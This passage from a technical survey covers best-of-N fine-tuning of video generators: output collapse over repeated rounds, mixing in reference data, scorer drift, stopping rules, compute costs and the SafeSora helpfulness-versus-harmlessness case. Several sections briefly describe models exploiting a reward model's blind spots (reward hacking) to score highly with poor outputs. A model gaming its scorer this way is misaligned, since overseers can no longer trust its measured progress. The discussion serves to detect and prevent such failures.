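
After enough rounds, the model makes almost nothing but aerial shots, even though people may only slightly prefer them. Strict best-of-four selection narrows the output faster. If aerial shots always scored highest, their share would rise from 10% to 34% after one round, 81% after two and 99.9% after three.

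Ferbach and colleagues saw the same thing with a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When they rewarded confidence in any class, the classes' shares of the output still diverged, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A video scorer that gives slightly higher scores to portraits than to crowds could have a similar effect.

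### Mixing in reference data

Adding unselected data to each round changes the limit. Let $c$ be the share of selected winners in the training mix, with the rest coming from a fixed reference set. Selection can make a video at most K times as common, but only the share $c$ of the new distribution comes from selection. If $cK$ is less than 1, an advantage cannot keep growing from round to round. For that case, Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the distance from the reference distribution:

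$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le-\log\!\left(1-\frac{c\,(K-1)}{1-c}\right),\qquad c<\frac1K$$

With K = 4, the winners must make up less than a quarter of the data. At 20%, the divergence never exceeds 1.39 nats, however many rounds follow, and the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value. Larger shares can be stable too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, selected images made up a third of the mix, and the classes stayed roughly even while the reward rose and then levelled off. In the kite example, if half the data come from the base model, aerial shots settle at about 27% instead of taking over.

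The reference set can be real footage or unselected videos from the base model. Base-model videos keep the generator near its starting point but also preserve its faults, some of which real clips can correct. *SIFT* (2026) trains a video model on motion that it generates from text alone, and keeps a small loss on real clips to preserve visual quality.

### When the selection is wrong, or preferences change

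Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied what happens when some of the people choosing samples are malicious, for example because a competitor hired them. The model still improves for genuine users if the malicious users' reward correlates positively with theirs. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, even when real data is added.

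Their large-K formula also describes a developer who relies entirely on a flawed preference model. If $\tilde r$ is that model's reward and $r$ is what people want, setting the malicious share to 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]=\mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\big(e^{r},e^{\tilde r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

A round helps only if the covariance is positive among the current model's videos. It may be positive at first, when the scorer is separating melted arms from intact ones. Once those obvious failures are rare, the remaining differences in score may come mostly from the scorer's biases, and the covariance can turn negative. A scorer that passed its test on the base model's videos therefore needs to be tested again on videos from later rounds.

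People's preferences may also shift as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) adds this to the theory by moving simulated users' tastes a little towards the average output after each round. Without reference data, an early advantage reinforces itself. In CIFAR-10 runs of 20 rounds, an initial taste for airplanes that changed slowly raised their share of the output from about 10% to over 95%, while an initial taste for cats shifted the output towards cats.

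With enough reference data, the system has a single stable outcome, whatever the initial preference. The proof requires far more reference data than seems necessary in practice. Even with fairly random choices (a sharpness setting of 1), it holds only if selected data makes up no more than about 0.3% of the mix. In the experiments, choices were much sharper and selected data made up 10% of the mix, yet the classes stayed close to even from both starting points.

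The content of the reference set also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When half the data was drawn evenly from all ten classes, all four fell short. A reference set designed to protect them kept all four above 8%, although it made up only a third of the mix. For video, this suggests choosing reference clips that contain what selection tends to remove, such as large movements or crowded scenes.

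### Does training on positive samples alone collapse?

Zheng and colleagues report the strongest evidence against repeated training on good samples. Their method, DiffusionNFT, has one loss term that pulls the model towards high-reward images and a second that pushes it away from low-reward ones. When they removed the second term, rewards collapsed "almost instantly" during online training. They contrast this with language models, for which training on good samples alone remains a strong baseline.

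The main text covers the result in one paragraph, with no curve, and the setup differs from best-of-N fine-tuning in several ways. The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 24 images per prompt. An image of average reward had a weight of 0.5, so mediocre images had substantial influence. The model also ran without guidance, which lowered its initial GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.24, so much of the early training data was poor.

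The positive term itself can also make large updates. It trains a blend of the old model's velocity and the new one's, with weight $\beta$ on the new one. If the positive term is alone, the best solution is

$$u_{\text{new}}=u_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\big(u_{+}-u_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where $u_+$ is the velocity that ordinary reward-weighted training would learn. With $\beta=1$ the two are the same, but with $\beta=0.1$ the model moves ten times as far. Zheng and colleagues used both values in their work and do not give the one for the collapsed run in that paragraph.

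Their other tests suggest that updating the data-generating model too often contributes to instability. Even with the negative term, training became unstable when the newest model always generated the data. Training was stable but very slow when the generating model lagged far behind. They settled on a lag that starts small and grows.

The collapse is therefore a reason for caution about many rapid updates, but it is weak evidence about a single offline round. In an offline round, the base model generates every candidate, so an error learned in training cannot enter the next batch of data. Anil and colleagues trained an image model on best-of-four winners, without a negative term, and its scores on new prompts rose. Dong and colleagues' image model also improved over repeated rounds. A video run with a few large rounds is closer to these experiments than to DiffusionNFT, though none of them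 tested video.

### An iterated run on video, with a changing scorer

The best-documented iterated run on video uses DPO instead of training on winners alone. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-IPO*, generated eight videos per caption, paired the best with the worst, and formed about 100,000 such pairs per round. Their loss also included ordinary training on the winners and on real clips. These are the VBench scores for CogVideoX-2B:

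| Round | Total | Semantic | Motion smoothness | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.91 | 75.83 | 97.73 | 60.82 |
| 1 | 81.69 | 77.01 | 97.84 | 61.55 |
| 2 | 82.42 | 77.97 | 98.03 | 62.35 |
| 3 | 82.74 | 78.00 | 98.17 | 62.31 |

By the third round, the semantic and aesthetic scores had stopped rising, and the total score rose less than half as much as in the second. Smoothness kept rising, but videos with less movement also score higher on smoothness, and the round-by-round table omits dynamic degree, which measures movement. Human raters preferred the final model's motion to the base model's, which makes a loss of movement less likely. The exact timing of the gains is uncertain because another table in the paper lists the second round's scores as those of a model trained for three rounds.

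Real clips accounted for much of the first round's gain. Without them, the total rose only to 81.17, and training on real clips alone lowered it to 80.63.

Yang and colleagues also updated the scorer between rounds, reasoning that artifacts become subtler as the generator improves. They had the scorer compare new videos several times and took the majority vote, then discarded uncertain judgments and trained the scorer on about 20,000 of the rest. In the fourth round, the VBench total fell from 82.74 to 82.33 with the old scorer and rose to 82.91 with an updated one. This is consistent with scorers going out of date, but the differences are small and come from single runs.

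Updating a scorer on its own judgments is risky, because taking a vote among them removes random errors but not consistent ones. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a related loop for language models. A model that exploits the reward model's blind spots produces poor outputs with high rewards, and retraining the reward model on feedback about these outputs then reinforces the same errors. New human comparisons of the latest model's videos are a safer basis for an update. After updating the scorer, the developer should also rescore videos from earlier rounds, because the old and new scores are not comparable.

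### When to stop

RAFT stops training when the reward levels off. This rule cannot detect reward hacking, because the reward is still rising while it happens. A better procedure compares each new model with both the previous one and the base model. The comparison with the base model matters because small losses add up. A model that loses 3% of its diversity per round has lost 26% after ten rounds.

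Before the first round, the developer sets aside about 200 prompts and generates four videos for each with the base model. Doing this twice, with different seeds, shows how much each measurement varies by chance. After every round, the new model generates videos for the same prompts, and the developer checks the following:

| What to measure | Warning sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
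| Preference model's score | Rises on training prompts but not on held-out ones | The model is memorising winners | Use new prompts and fewer epochs |
| Score from a second preference model | Falls while the first one's score rises | Reward hacking | Go back one round and check the scorer with human ratings |
| Difference between seeds | Falls steadily | One type of video is taking over | Add reference data or stop |
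| Dynamic degree | Moves well away from the base model's level | The scorer favours still or restless clips | Change the ranking and repeat the round |
| Spread of scores within each prompt | Approaches zero | The scorer finds little left to select | Stop, or test a better scorer |
| Human comparison with the previous round | The new model loses | The automatic scores miss something | Go back one round |

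The second preference model should be trained on different data from the first and must not be used to select winners. With 200 pairs, the human comparison has a margin of error of about seven points, so a 54% win rate is not evidence of progress.

Comparing the winners' motion with that of all candidates can reveal a problem before training, as described in the section on ranking. According to *Waver* (2025), a technical report on a video generator, the amount of motion in the training clips is critical to motion in the output. Its developers filtered out static clips, but their motion score missed some slow-motion videos and animated still images, so a person should also watch a sample of the winners. Another option is to reward motion directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) includes a motion-tracking reward among its video rewards and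 reports VBench results alongside the reward scores.

If a warning sign exceeds chance variation, the developer should return to the last model without it, which requires saving the weights from every round. Choosing the best round by its results on the held-out prompts makes those results slightly too optimistic, so the final evaluation needs a different set of prompts. Benchmarks used to guide training have the same problem. Yang and colleagues monitored VBench during training and updated the scorer when performance dropped, so their VBench gains do not come from a fully independent test.

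## What a run costs

Generating the candidates usually takes far more computation than training on the winners. With $P$ prompts and $N$ candidates for each, one round costs

$$C=P\,N\,\big(t_{\text{denoise}}+t_{\text{decode}}+t_{\text{score}}\big)+C_{\text{train}}$$

The three times are in GPU-seconds per video, and $C_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used for fine-tuning. Eight GPUs running for one hour use eight GPU-hours. Each additional round adds the same amount.

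### What makes each term grow

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, timed open video generators on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. They also derived a formula for the cost of Wan2.1-1.3B. The network divides the latent of a video with $T$ frames and $H\times W$ pixels into tokens, and their number is

$$\ell=\left(1+\frac{T}{4}\right)\frac{H}{16}\,\frac{W}{16}$$

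The attention layers compare every token with every other, so the compute they need grows with the square of $\ell$. For 81 frames at 720 × 1280 pixels, the formula gives 76,500 tokens, and these comparisons take about 84% of the compute in each denoising step. At this size, doubling the number of frames multiplies the compute per step by about 3.5, and doubling both height and width multiplies it by about 14.

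| Term | Grows with |
|---|---|
| Denoising | Number of steps (linearly); height × width × frames (almost quadratically for large videos); doubles with guidance |
| Decoding | Height × width × frames (linearly) |
| Scoring | Size of the scorer, and the number and size of the frames it receives |
| Training | Number of winners and epochs; height × width × frames, as for denoising |

Training compute doesn't depend on N or on the number of denoising steps, because each update uses one winner at one noise level. Denoising usually takes most of the remaining compute. With guidance, a 50-step video needs 100 passes through the generator, while most scorers need one pass over far fewer tokens. Delavande and colleagues found that decoding was also a small part of the total.

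### The SafeSora run

Dai and colleagues had slightly more than 10,000 prompts and held out 1,000 for evaluation, which leaves about 9,000 for training. They do not say how many candidate videos they generated per prompt, but five is a reasonable assumption because they used five rewrites per prompt to train their prompt refiner. At five per prompt, a run would require generating about 45,000 videos.

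They report that VideoCrafter2 took about 6 seconds to generate a 16-frame video "utilizing 8 H800 GPUs", with different GPUs working on different videos. This is ambiguous. If the eight GPUs together finished one video every 6 seconds, the 45,000 videos took 75 hours, or 600 GPU-hours. If each GPU finished one every 6 seconds, the videos took about 9 hours, or 75 GPU-hours. The first reading fits the wording slightly better, since the quoted phrase ties the time to all eight GPUs.

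Fine-tuning took less than an hour on the same eight GPUs, which is at most about 10% of the total time on the faster reading and 1% on the slower one.

The formula excludes reward model training and the videos used to train the prompt refiner. Training the reward model took up to two hours on eight H800s, after people had labelled the comparisons. For the refiner, Dai and colleagues generated one video from the original wording and five from rewrites for each of 9,000 prompts, or 54,000 in total. If they generated new videos in each of the three epochs, the total was 162,000, and training the refiner took more compute than training the video model.

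### The same run with newer generators

VideoCrafter2's clips are short and small by current standards. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, a survey from November 2026, note that large video models take minutes per clip even on data-centre GPUs. With the timings that Delavande and colleagues measured at each model's default settings, 45,000 videos would cost:

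| Generator | Frames and size | Seconds per video | GPU-hours | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 121 at 512 × 704 | 9.7 | 121 | 15 hours |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49 at 480 × 720 | 124 | 1,550 | 8 days |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 81 at 720 × 1280 | 410 | 5,125 | 27 days |
| Wan2.1-14B | 81 at 720 × 1280 | 1,875 | 23,438 | 122 days |

The 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 used about 415 watt-hours per video. Generating the whole set would therefore take nearly 19 megawatt-hours, which is more energy than most research groups could use for a baseline.

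Much of the compute time is due to the resolution. At 480 × 832 pixels, one Wan2.1-1.3B video would take about 93 seconds by the formula instead of 410, which reduces the total to roughly 1,160 GPU-hours. These timings are for a standard public implementation without special optimisation. The Wan developers report a speed-up of up to 1.62 times from caching, which reuses intermediate results between steps, and about 1.27 times from lower numerical precision. If the two gains multiply, they could roughly halve the compute time.

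Distillation saves much more. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TurboDiffusion*, combined it with sparse attention, which skips most comparisons between tokens, and with 8-bit arithmetic. They timed five-second videos on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card:

| Generator | Original | FastVideo, an earlier fast version | TurboDiffusion | GPU-hours for 45,000 videos, original and TurboDiffusion |
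|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B, 480p | 184 s | 5.3 s | 1.9 s | 2,300 and 24 |
| Wan2.1-14B, 720p | 4,767 s | 72.6 s | 24 s | 59,588 and 300 |

With eight cards, the smaller model would finish in three hours. But the timings leave out text encoding and video decoding, which matter much more for a fast model. Suppose decoding and scoring together take 2 seconds per video. That adds 0.5% to the total time for a video that takes 410 seconds to denoise, but more than doubles it for one that takes 1.9 seconds. A developer who uses a distilled generator should time the whole process before choosing N.

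The evidence on quality is also limited. Zhang and colleagues compared the versions by showing frames side by side and gave no benchmark scores. They tested with three denoising steps but recommend four for the best quality. Neither comparison measures how much the videos vary between seeds, and distillation tends to reduce that variation.

### Two measured training budgets

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* gives costs for a complete reinforcement learning run on Wan2.1-1.3B. Its method, RVM, multiplies the ordinary velocity loss by a reward that can be positive or negative. Each iteration generates eight videos for each of 32 prompts, scores them and updates the model. The paper compares this with two versions of GRPO:

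| Method | GPU-hours per 256 videos | GPU-seconds per video |
|---|---|---|
| RVM | 5.8 | 82 |
| FlowGRPO | 13.5 | 190 |
| DanceGRPO | 14.5 | 204 |

Each figure includes generation (which the paper calls rollout), scoring and updates. RVM needs less compute for generation because it uses a deterministic solver without guidance, and for updates because it trains at fewer noise levels. Its full run of 90 iterations took about 525 GPU-hours and generated 23,040 videos. For DanceGRPO, the paper estimates 6,171 GPU-hours by extrapolating measured timings to 220 iterations of 512 videos each. The two runs differ in size, so their totals don't show how much compute each method needs to reach the same quality.

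At RVM's rate of 82 GPU-seconds per video, best-of-N fine-tuning with 45,000 candidates would take about 1,020 GPU-hours, and probably less because only the winners need updates. That rate is for small videos of 53 frames at 480 × 832 pixels, generated in 16 denoising steps.

Dropping guidance is also riskier for best-of-N fine-tuning than for RVM. Without guidance, the base model's VBench total fell from 83.10 to 76.02. RVM can recover because it updates the model many times and generates new videos after each iteration, while a single offline round of best-of-N would train on the best videos from a much weaker set.

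Bao, Lv and colleagues (2025) advertise a much smaller figure, four GPU-hours of fine-tuning, in the title of *GigaVideo-1*. They also started from Wan2.1-1.3B and used reward weighting, with scores from a frozen vision-language model. One epoch took 0.90 hours on four GPUs, or 3.6 GPU-hours. That covers training on the videos that passed a filter, for one of the 17 quality dimensions they targeted.

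The figure for a run does not seem to include the work before training. The data contained about 13,000 videos from several generators, and a language model wrote many of the prompts. If the original Wan2.1-1.3B had generated all the videos at 184 seconds each, it would have needed about 660 GPU-hours. TurboDiffusion would have needed about 7 GPU-hours, which is still more than the training took.

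The advertised average gain of about 4% also comes from fine-tuning for one dimension at a time. Covering all 17 dimensions this way would take about 61 GPU-hours if each run took as long as the first. When Bao and colleagues trained one model for all 17, its average score rose from 52.12 to 54.27, roughly half the advertised gain.

Their experiments still give an estimate of $C_{\text{train}}$. Ordinary fine-tuning on the unfiltered data took 5.75 hours per epoch on four GPUs, or 23 GPU-hours. That is about 6 GPU-seconds per generated video, so one epoch on 9,000 winners would take around 16 GPU-hours. Generating the 45,000 candidates with the original model would take about 140 times as many GPU-hours.

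### Paying in advance or at every request

Best-of-N sampling costs N − 1 extra videos for every request, while fine-tuning costs $PN$ videos once. If the fine-tuned model's single video is as good as the best of N from the base model, the costs are equal after $R$ requests:

$$R=\frac{P\,N}{N-1}$$

For 10,000 training prompts and N = 4, fine-tuning breaks even at 40,000 / 3, or about 13,300 requests. The break-even point depends mainly on the number of training prompts. With the same prompts, it is 20,000 requests for N = 2 and 10,667 for N = 16. For any N, it is higher than the number of training prompts.

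The simple formula leaves out scoring and training. If generating a video costs $g$ GPU-seconds and scoring it costs $s$, the complete version is

$$R=\frac{P\,N\,(g+s)+C_{\text{train}}}{(N-1)\,g+N\,s}$$

With $g$ = 184, 18 GPU-hours of training and an assumed $s$ of 2, the result is about 13,400, so the omission hardly matters for a slow generator.

A more important assumption is that fine-tuning delivers the full benefit of selection. If the fine-tuned model only matches the best of two, it replaces one extra video per request instead of three, and the break-even point rises to 40,000 requests. If it is worse than the base model, it never breaks even.

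A service with 1,000 requests a day would reach 13,300 requests in two weeks. A research model may never reach that number, and a popular model may be replaced before it does. With few users, selecting videos at request time is cheaper and easier to reverse if the scorer turns out to be biased.

Fast generators strengthen the case for selection at request time. With the 1.9-second version of Wan2.1-1.3B, four candidates take 7.6 seconds of denoising, compared with 184 seconds for a single video from the original. The candidates can also be generated on separate GPUs, so the user doesn't have to wait longer. Fine-tuning still saves computation if there are enough requests, but a team may reasonably decide that saving a few seconds per request doesn't justify a training run.

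### Cheaper candidates and their risks

Most ways to save on generation judge a candidate before paying for the finished video. Their value depends on the correlation $r$ between the early score and the final score among candidates for the same prompt. As with scorer error, only a fraction $r$ of the lead carries over, so the expected gain is $r\,e_N$ standard deviations. For a generator that normally uses 50 steps, some options are:

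| Procedure for one prompt | Denoising steps | Expected gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Four finished videos | 200 | 1.03 |
| Two finished videos | 100 | 0.56 |
| Four 8-step drafts, then one finished video | 82 | 1.03 × $r$ |
| Four candidates to step 13, then only the best | 89 | 1.03 × $r$ |

The last two procedures use slightly less compute than generating two finished videos, and they give a better winner if $r$ is above about 0.55. Below that, reducing N to 2 is simpler and more effective, and uses nearly as little compute. A developer can measure $r$ by finishing every candidate for about 100 prompts and comparing the early and final scores within each prompt.

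**Drafts with fewer steps.** With a deterministic solver, a draft and a finished video that start from the same noise should share much of their composition, but a draft with too few steps is a poor guide to the finished video. According to Mao and colleagues, good solvers need only tens of network evaluations, but standard samplers cause visible damage with fewer than ten. In the velocity-matching paper's test of Wan2.1-1.3B with guidance, the VBench total was 83.10 at 16 steps, 73.62 at five and 64.39 at four. At four steps, the ranking may reflect which video was least damaged by the coarse sampling, and that video may not be the best one after 50 steps.

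The same test suggests that 16 steps may also be enough for the finished candidates, which would make drafts unnecessary. The solver in that test can evaluate the network more than once per step, so the saving has to be calculated from measured time rather than from the step count alone.

A distilled model can also produce drafts, and it makes a clean video in three or four steps. But its weights differ from the original model's, so the same noise may lead to a different scene, and its ranking of seeds may not hold for the original model.

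**Low-resolution or short drafts.** A 480p draft from Wan2.1-1.3B takes less than a quarter of the compute of a 720p video, according to Delavande and colleagues' formula. But the two sizes need noise blocks of different shapes, so the same seed usually gives an unrelated video at each size. As a result, $r$ within a prompt is close to zero and the ranking is useless for choosing seeds. Drafts with fewer frames have the same problem. One solution is to enlarge the winning draft, add some noise and denoise it again at full size, which keeps the composition but may introduce new faults.

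Training directly on the small winners is simpler, and the updates also take less compute. But the model may improve at the small size and get worse at the size people use, just as higher-resolution training weakened Dong and colleagues' image model at 256 × 256 pixels. Short clips also leave out events that come late. A one-second draft of the kite prompt may not show whether the child lets go.

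The developer can also stop weak candidates early by pausing all of them partway through denoising, predicting each finished video from its noisy latent, and continuing only with the most promising one. Unlike making separate drafts, this wastes none of the winner's denoising. In Anil and colleagues' image experiments, about 41% of the variance in the final score was still undetermined after a quarter of the steps. A perfect predictor at that stage would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the final score, so the gain at N = 4 would be 0.79 standard deviations, with less than half the compute needed to finish all four.

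A real scorer will do worse because it was trained on finished videos and the predictions are blurred. Bao and colleagues scored such intermediate frames during training. Accuracy on the human-interaction dimension was 79.33, compared with 80.67 when they scored finished videos beforehand, and an epoch took 7.74 hours instead of 0.90. They attribute the lower accuracy to the unreliable intermediate frames. The difference is small, and they used the scores as weights rather than to stop candidates, so this is only weak evidence against early stopping. Early stopping can also favour still scenes, which become recognisable sooner than complicated movements. A candidate with complicated movement may be dropped before the movement is clear.

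If a scorer works directly on latents, the rejected candidates don't need to be decoded. This saves very little with a slow generator, where decoding is a small share of the compute, but it could matter with a distilled one. The developer has to train the scorer for one latent space, so a generator with a different encoder would need a new scorer. The scorer can also miss faults that appear only in the decoded frames, such as flicker. People can check the selection by decoding the winners and a random sample of the rejected videos.

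The safest way to save money is to keep all the candidates, not just the winners. The developer can use the same scored videos to build pairs for DPO and weighted examples for RWR, or to check which videos would have won with a smaller N. If a better preference model appears, the developer can rescore the saved videos for a small fraction of the original cost.

Storage costs little in comparison. A Wan2.1 latent for 81 frames at 480 × 832 pixels has about 2.1 million values, or 4.2 megabytes at 16-bit precision, so 45,000 of them fit in 190 gigabytes. Each one should be stored with its prompt, seed, sampler settings, model version and scores. After several rounds of training, the saved videos no longer show the current model's faults, because they came from an older version. If several methods train on the same set of candidates, any scene missing from that set is missing from the training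 data of all of them.

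## A complete run: SafeSora and the problem of harmful prompts

Dai and colleagues wanted their generator to become both more helpful and less harmful. About half of their training prompts could lead to harmful videos, so following the prompt well often conflicted with staying safe.

### The dataset and its scorers

SafeSora contains 14,711 prompts, 57,333 generated videos and 51,691 comparisons between two videos made for the same prompt. Users of online video generators wrote 44.54% of the prompts, and the researchers constructed the rest.

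Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, they compared two videos on instruction following, correctness, informativeness and aesthetics, then chose the more helpful one overall. Instruction following correlated most strongly with the overall choice, at 0.85. For harmlessness, they checked each video against 12 categories, such as violence, crime and discrimination, then chose the safer one. They judged each video together with its prompt, so a bland clip can count as harmful if it fulfills a harmful request.

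Dai and colleagues used the separate judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmlessness. Both add a scoring head to Video-LLaVA, a vision-language model, and take eight frames per video as input. The reward model matches annotators' preferences on 65.29% of pairs, and the cost model matches their safety judgments on 72.41%. The cost model's figure may be slightly inflated, because the researchers discarded comparisons in which an annotator marked only one video as harmful but called it the safer one.

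SafeSora also trains a moderation model that classifies each video as safe or unsafe instead of scoring it. The model agrees with human labels 82.94% of the time.

### Training the prompt refiner

Many user prompts are too vague to produce a good video, so SafeSora includes a prompt refiner, a language model that rewrites them. Dai and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B and first fine-tuned it on rewrites by GPT-4 and other language models. They then applied best-of-N fine-tuning to the refiner itself:

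1. The refiner writes five versions of a prompt, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. VideoCrafter2 generates videos from the five versions and from the original prompt.
3. The reward and cost models score each video, and a weighted sum combines the two scores.
4. The refiner trains on the wording that led to the highest-scoring video.

Here the best prompt is selected, and the videos are used only to compare the candidates. Including the original prompt lets the refiner learn to leave a good prompt unchanged. But unless all six prompts use the same starting noise, a mediocre rewrite can win because of a lucky seed.

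The first stage may also have given the refiner inconsistent training on safety. Among the dataset examples that Dai and colleagues print, one rewrite adds gory detail to a violent prompt, while another softens a disturbing one.

### Training the video model

The trained refiner then rewrote the training prompts to reduce harmful content and add detail. VideoCrafter2 generated several videos from each rewrite with different seeds, and the two scorers ranked them. Dai and colleagues kept the top k videos, paired them with the original prompts, and fine-tuned VideoCrafter2 on these pairs.

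| | Refiner | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-7B | VideoCrafter2 |
| Candidates per prompt | Five rewrites and the original | Several videos (N not given) |
| Training examples | The best wording | The top k videos (k not given) |
| Learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| Batch size | Not given | 2, with 2 gradient accumulation steps |

Pairing the videos with the original prompts trains the generator to do some of what the refiner does. If the refiner expands "a kite on a beach" into a detailed scene, the generator learns to produce a similar scene from the short prompt. For a harmful prompt, it learns to produce a video that matches a milder request.

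This pairing also makes the result hard to interpret. A generator trained on randomly chosen videos from the rewritten prompts might also improve, because the rewrites are better. Dai and colleagues did not train such a model, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from selection and how much from rewriting. They also scored each video against its rewritten prompt, so a winning video could have scored well but not matched the user's original request.

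The main text and the appendix describe different procedures. In the main text, each training iteration begins with new outputs from the model being trained. In the appendix, the original VideoCrafter2 generated the videos, so the video model had one offline round, although the refiner was trained in a loop. SafeSora is therefore not evidence that repeated rounds work for a video generator.

Without N and k, nobody can reproduce the run exactly or work out how strong the selection was. The paper's description would fit keeping the best of 16 videos or the top three of five. Under the normal model from the section on candidates, the best of 16 scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, while the top three of five average only 0.55 above.

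### Helpfulness improved, but harmlessness barely changed

Dai and colleagues generated videos for the held-out prompts before and after fine-tuning and scored them with the reward and cost models. They report an obvious shift in helpfulness but say the shifts in harmlessness were "not pronounced". They show the score distributions but do not give average gains, and they did not have people compare the videos.

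The same scorers selected the training videos and evaluated the result. The rise in helpfulness therefore shows that the generator learned to produce videos that score higher on the reward model, whose rankings differ from annotators' on about a third of pairs. The weak result for harmlessness is more informative, because using the same scorer twice should have made an improvement easier to find, and errors in the cost model can't explain why its own score hardly changed.

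The mix of prompts explains part of the weak result. About half the prompts were neutral, and most of their videos were probably harmless already. If harmlessness improved by 0.4 standard deviations on harmful prompts and not at all on neutral ones, the average improvement would be only 0.2. Separate results for the two groups would show whether this happened.

Dai and colleagues write that their method has low efficiency and "struggles with managing the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness".

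### How the weights decide the winner

On potentially harmful prompts, the video judged more helpful was also judged more harmful in 53.39% of pairs, so a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness has to sacrifice one for the other in those pairs.

Suppose that a prompt asks for a violent scene and the generator produces four candidates. The scores below are invented and measure standard deviations from the group's average, with higher harmlessness meaning a safer video. The last three columns show the weighted sum for different weights on helpfulness:

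| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 70% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violent scene, as requested | 1.2 | −1.3 | **0.45** | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| An argument without injuries | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.36 | **0.40** | 0.46 |
| An empty street | −1.4 | 1.1 | −0.65 | −0.15 | **0.60** |
| A blurred fight | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.26 |

Best-of-N selects the violent scene if helpfulness has more than 67% of the weight, and the empty street if it has less than 26%. In between, it selects the video of the argument, which is probably what most developers would want. If the generator had not produced that video, best-of-N would have selected either a harmful video or one that ignores the prompt, whatever the weights.

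Dai and colleagues do not give their weights, and even equal weights would not have guaranteed equal influence.

The figure of 53.39% sounds like a severe conflict, but two unrelated preferences would contradict each other in 50% of pairs. Under the normal model, 53.39% corresponds to a correlation of only −0.11 between helpfulness and harmlessness. With this correlation, choosing the best of four candidates should usually improve both:

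| Influence of helpfulness on the ranking | Expected gain in helpfulness | Expected gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 1.03 | −0.11 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of each score and apply to the selected videos, not the fine-tuned model. They suggest that the average conflict was too weak to prevent an improvement unless helpfulness had about 80% or more of the influence. An unbalanced sum could therefore explain the result. The developer could have detected the imbalance by comparing the winners' harmlessness scores with those of all candidates.

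The calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes that the scorers' outputs are related in the same way as the annotators' preferences. It also uses comparisons that include videos from different generators, and the conflict may be stronger among videos from VideoCrafter2 alone. In Dai and colleagues' comparison of four open generators, VideoCrafter2 was one of the more helpful models but was less harmless.

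Developers still combine safety with other goals in this way. *TeleBoost* (2026), a framework for fine-tuning video generators, uses safety as one of several scores in a joint reward, but adjusts the balance during training. Li and colleagues' survey lists safe generation as an open problem.

### Safe candidates may be safe by accident

Another possible cause is a shortage of safe candidates for harmful prompts, but the SafeSora data suggest that this was not generally the case. The dataset has 26,201 videos for potentially harmful prompts and about 13,600 with a harm label. Even if every labelled video came from a harmful prompt, 48% of the videos for those prompts would still be safe.

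The figures are similar for newer generators. *Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-video models on SafeSora prompts. A classifier judged 41% to 75% of the videos safe, depending on the model, and 24% to 46% on a second benchmark, SafeWatch-Bench.

If each candidate has a 50% chance of being safe, four candidates include at least one safe video 94% of the time. If the chance is 24%, the figure is 67%. Both figures are optimistic because the chance of a safe video varies between prompts. One prompt may produce safe videos almost every time and another almost never, so many prompts can have no safe candidate even when the average chance is 50%.

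Why a video is safe also matters. Dai and colleagues tested four open generators on 300 prompts designed to elicit harmful content and found that most of the harmless videos came from generators failing to follow the prompt, as with the empty street in the example. Training on such videos can teach the generator to ignore prompts, which is a poor form of safety and may also affect how it responds to harmless requests.

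This could have undone part of the improvement in harmlessness. Selection on neutral prompts favors videos that follow instructions, so the generator may also become better at following harmful prompts. It would then lose some of the safety that came from failing to follow them. Selection on the harmful prompts would have the opposite effect, and the two could cancel out. No experiment in the paper tests this, but a developer could by fine-tuning one model on the neutral prompts alone and measuring its harmlessness on the harmful ones.

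### Requiring safety before ranking by helpfulness

The simplest way to stop helpfulness from outweighing harm is to discard unsafe candidates first and then choose the most helpful of the rest. In the example, requiring an above-average harmlessness score leaves the videos of the argument and the empty street, and we choose the argument because it is more helpful.

The cost model is poorly suited to this test because it was trained only on comparisons between videos made for the same prompt. The moderation classifier is a better choice because it was trained on labels for individual videos. But its labels differ from human labels on about one video in six, so a person should check a sample of the videos that pass.

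The developer also needs a rule for prompts with no safe candidate. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of language models, accepts only responses with a cost score below 0.1 and skips the prompt if none qualifies. Skipping avoids training on a harmful winner but leaves the most difficult prompts out of training. For video, the developer could instead generate more candidates from a softened version of the prompt and pair the winner with the original prompt, as SafeSora did.

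The same study gives a reason to test again after any later training. A model trained with DPO, using the study's own rule for choosing among the safe responses, gave harmful responses 13.29% of the time. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate rose to 60.83%.

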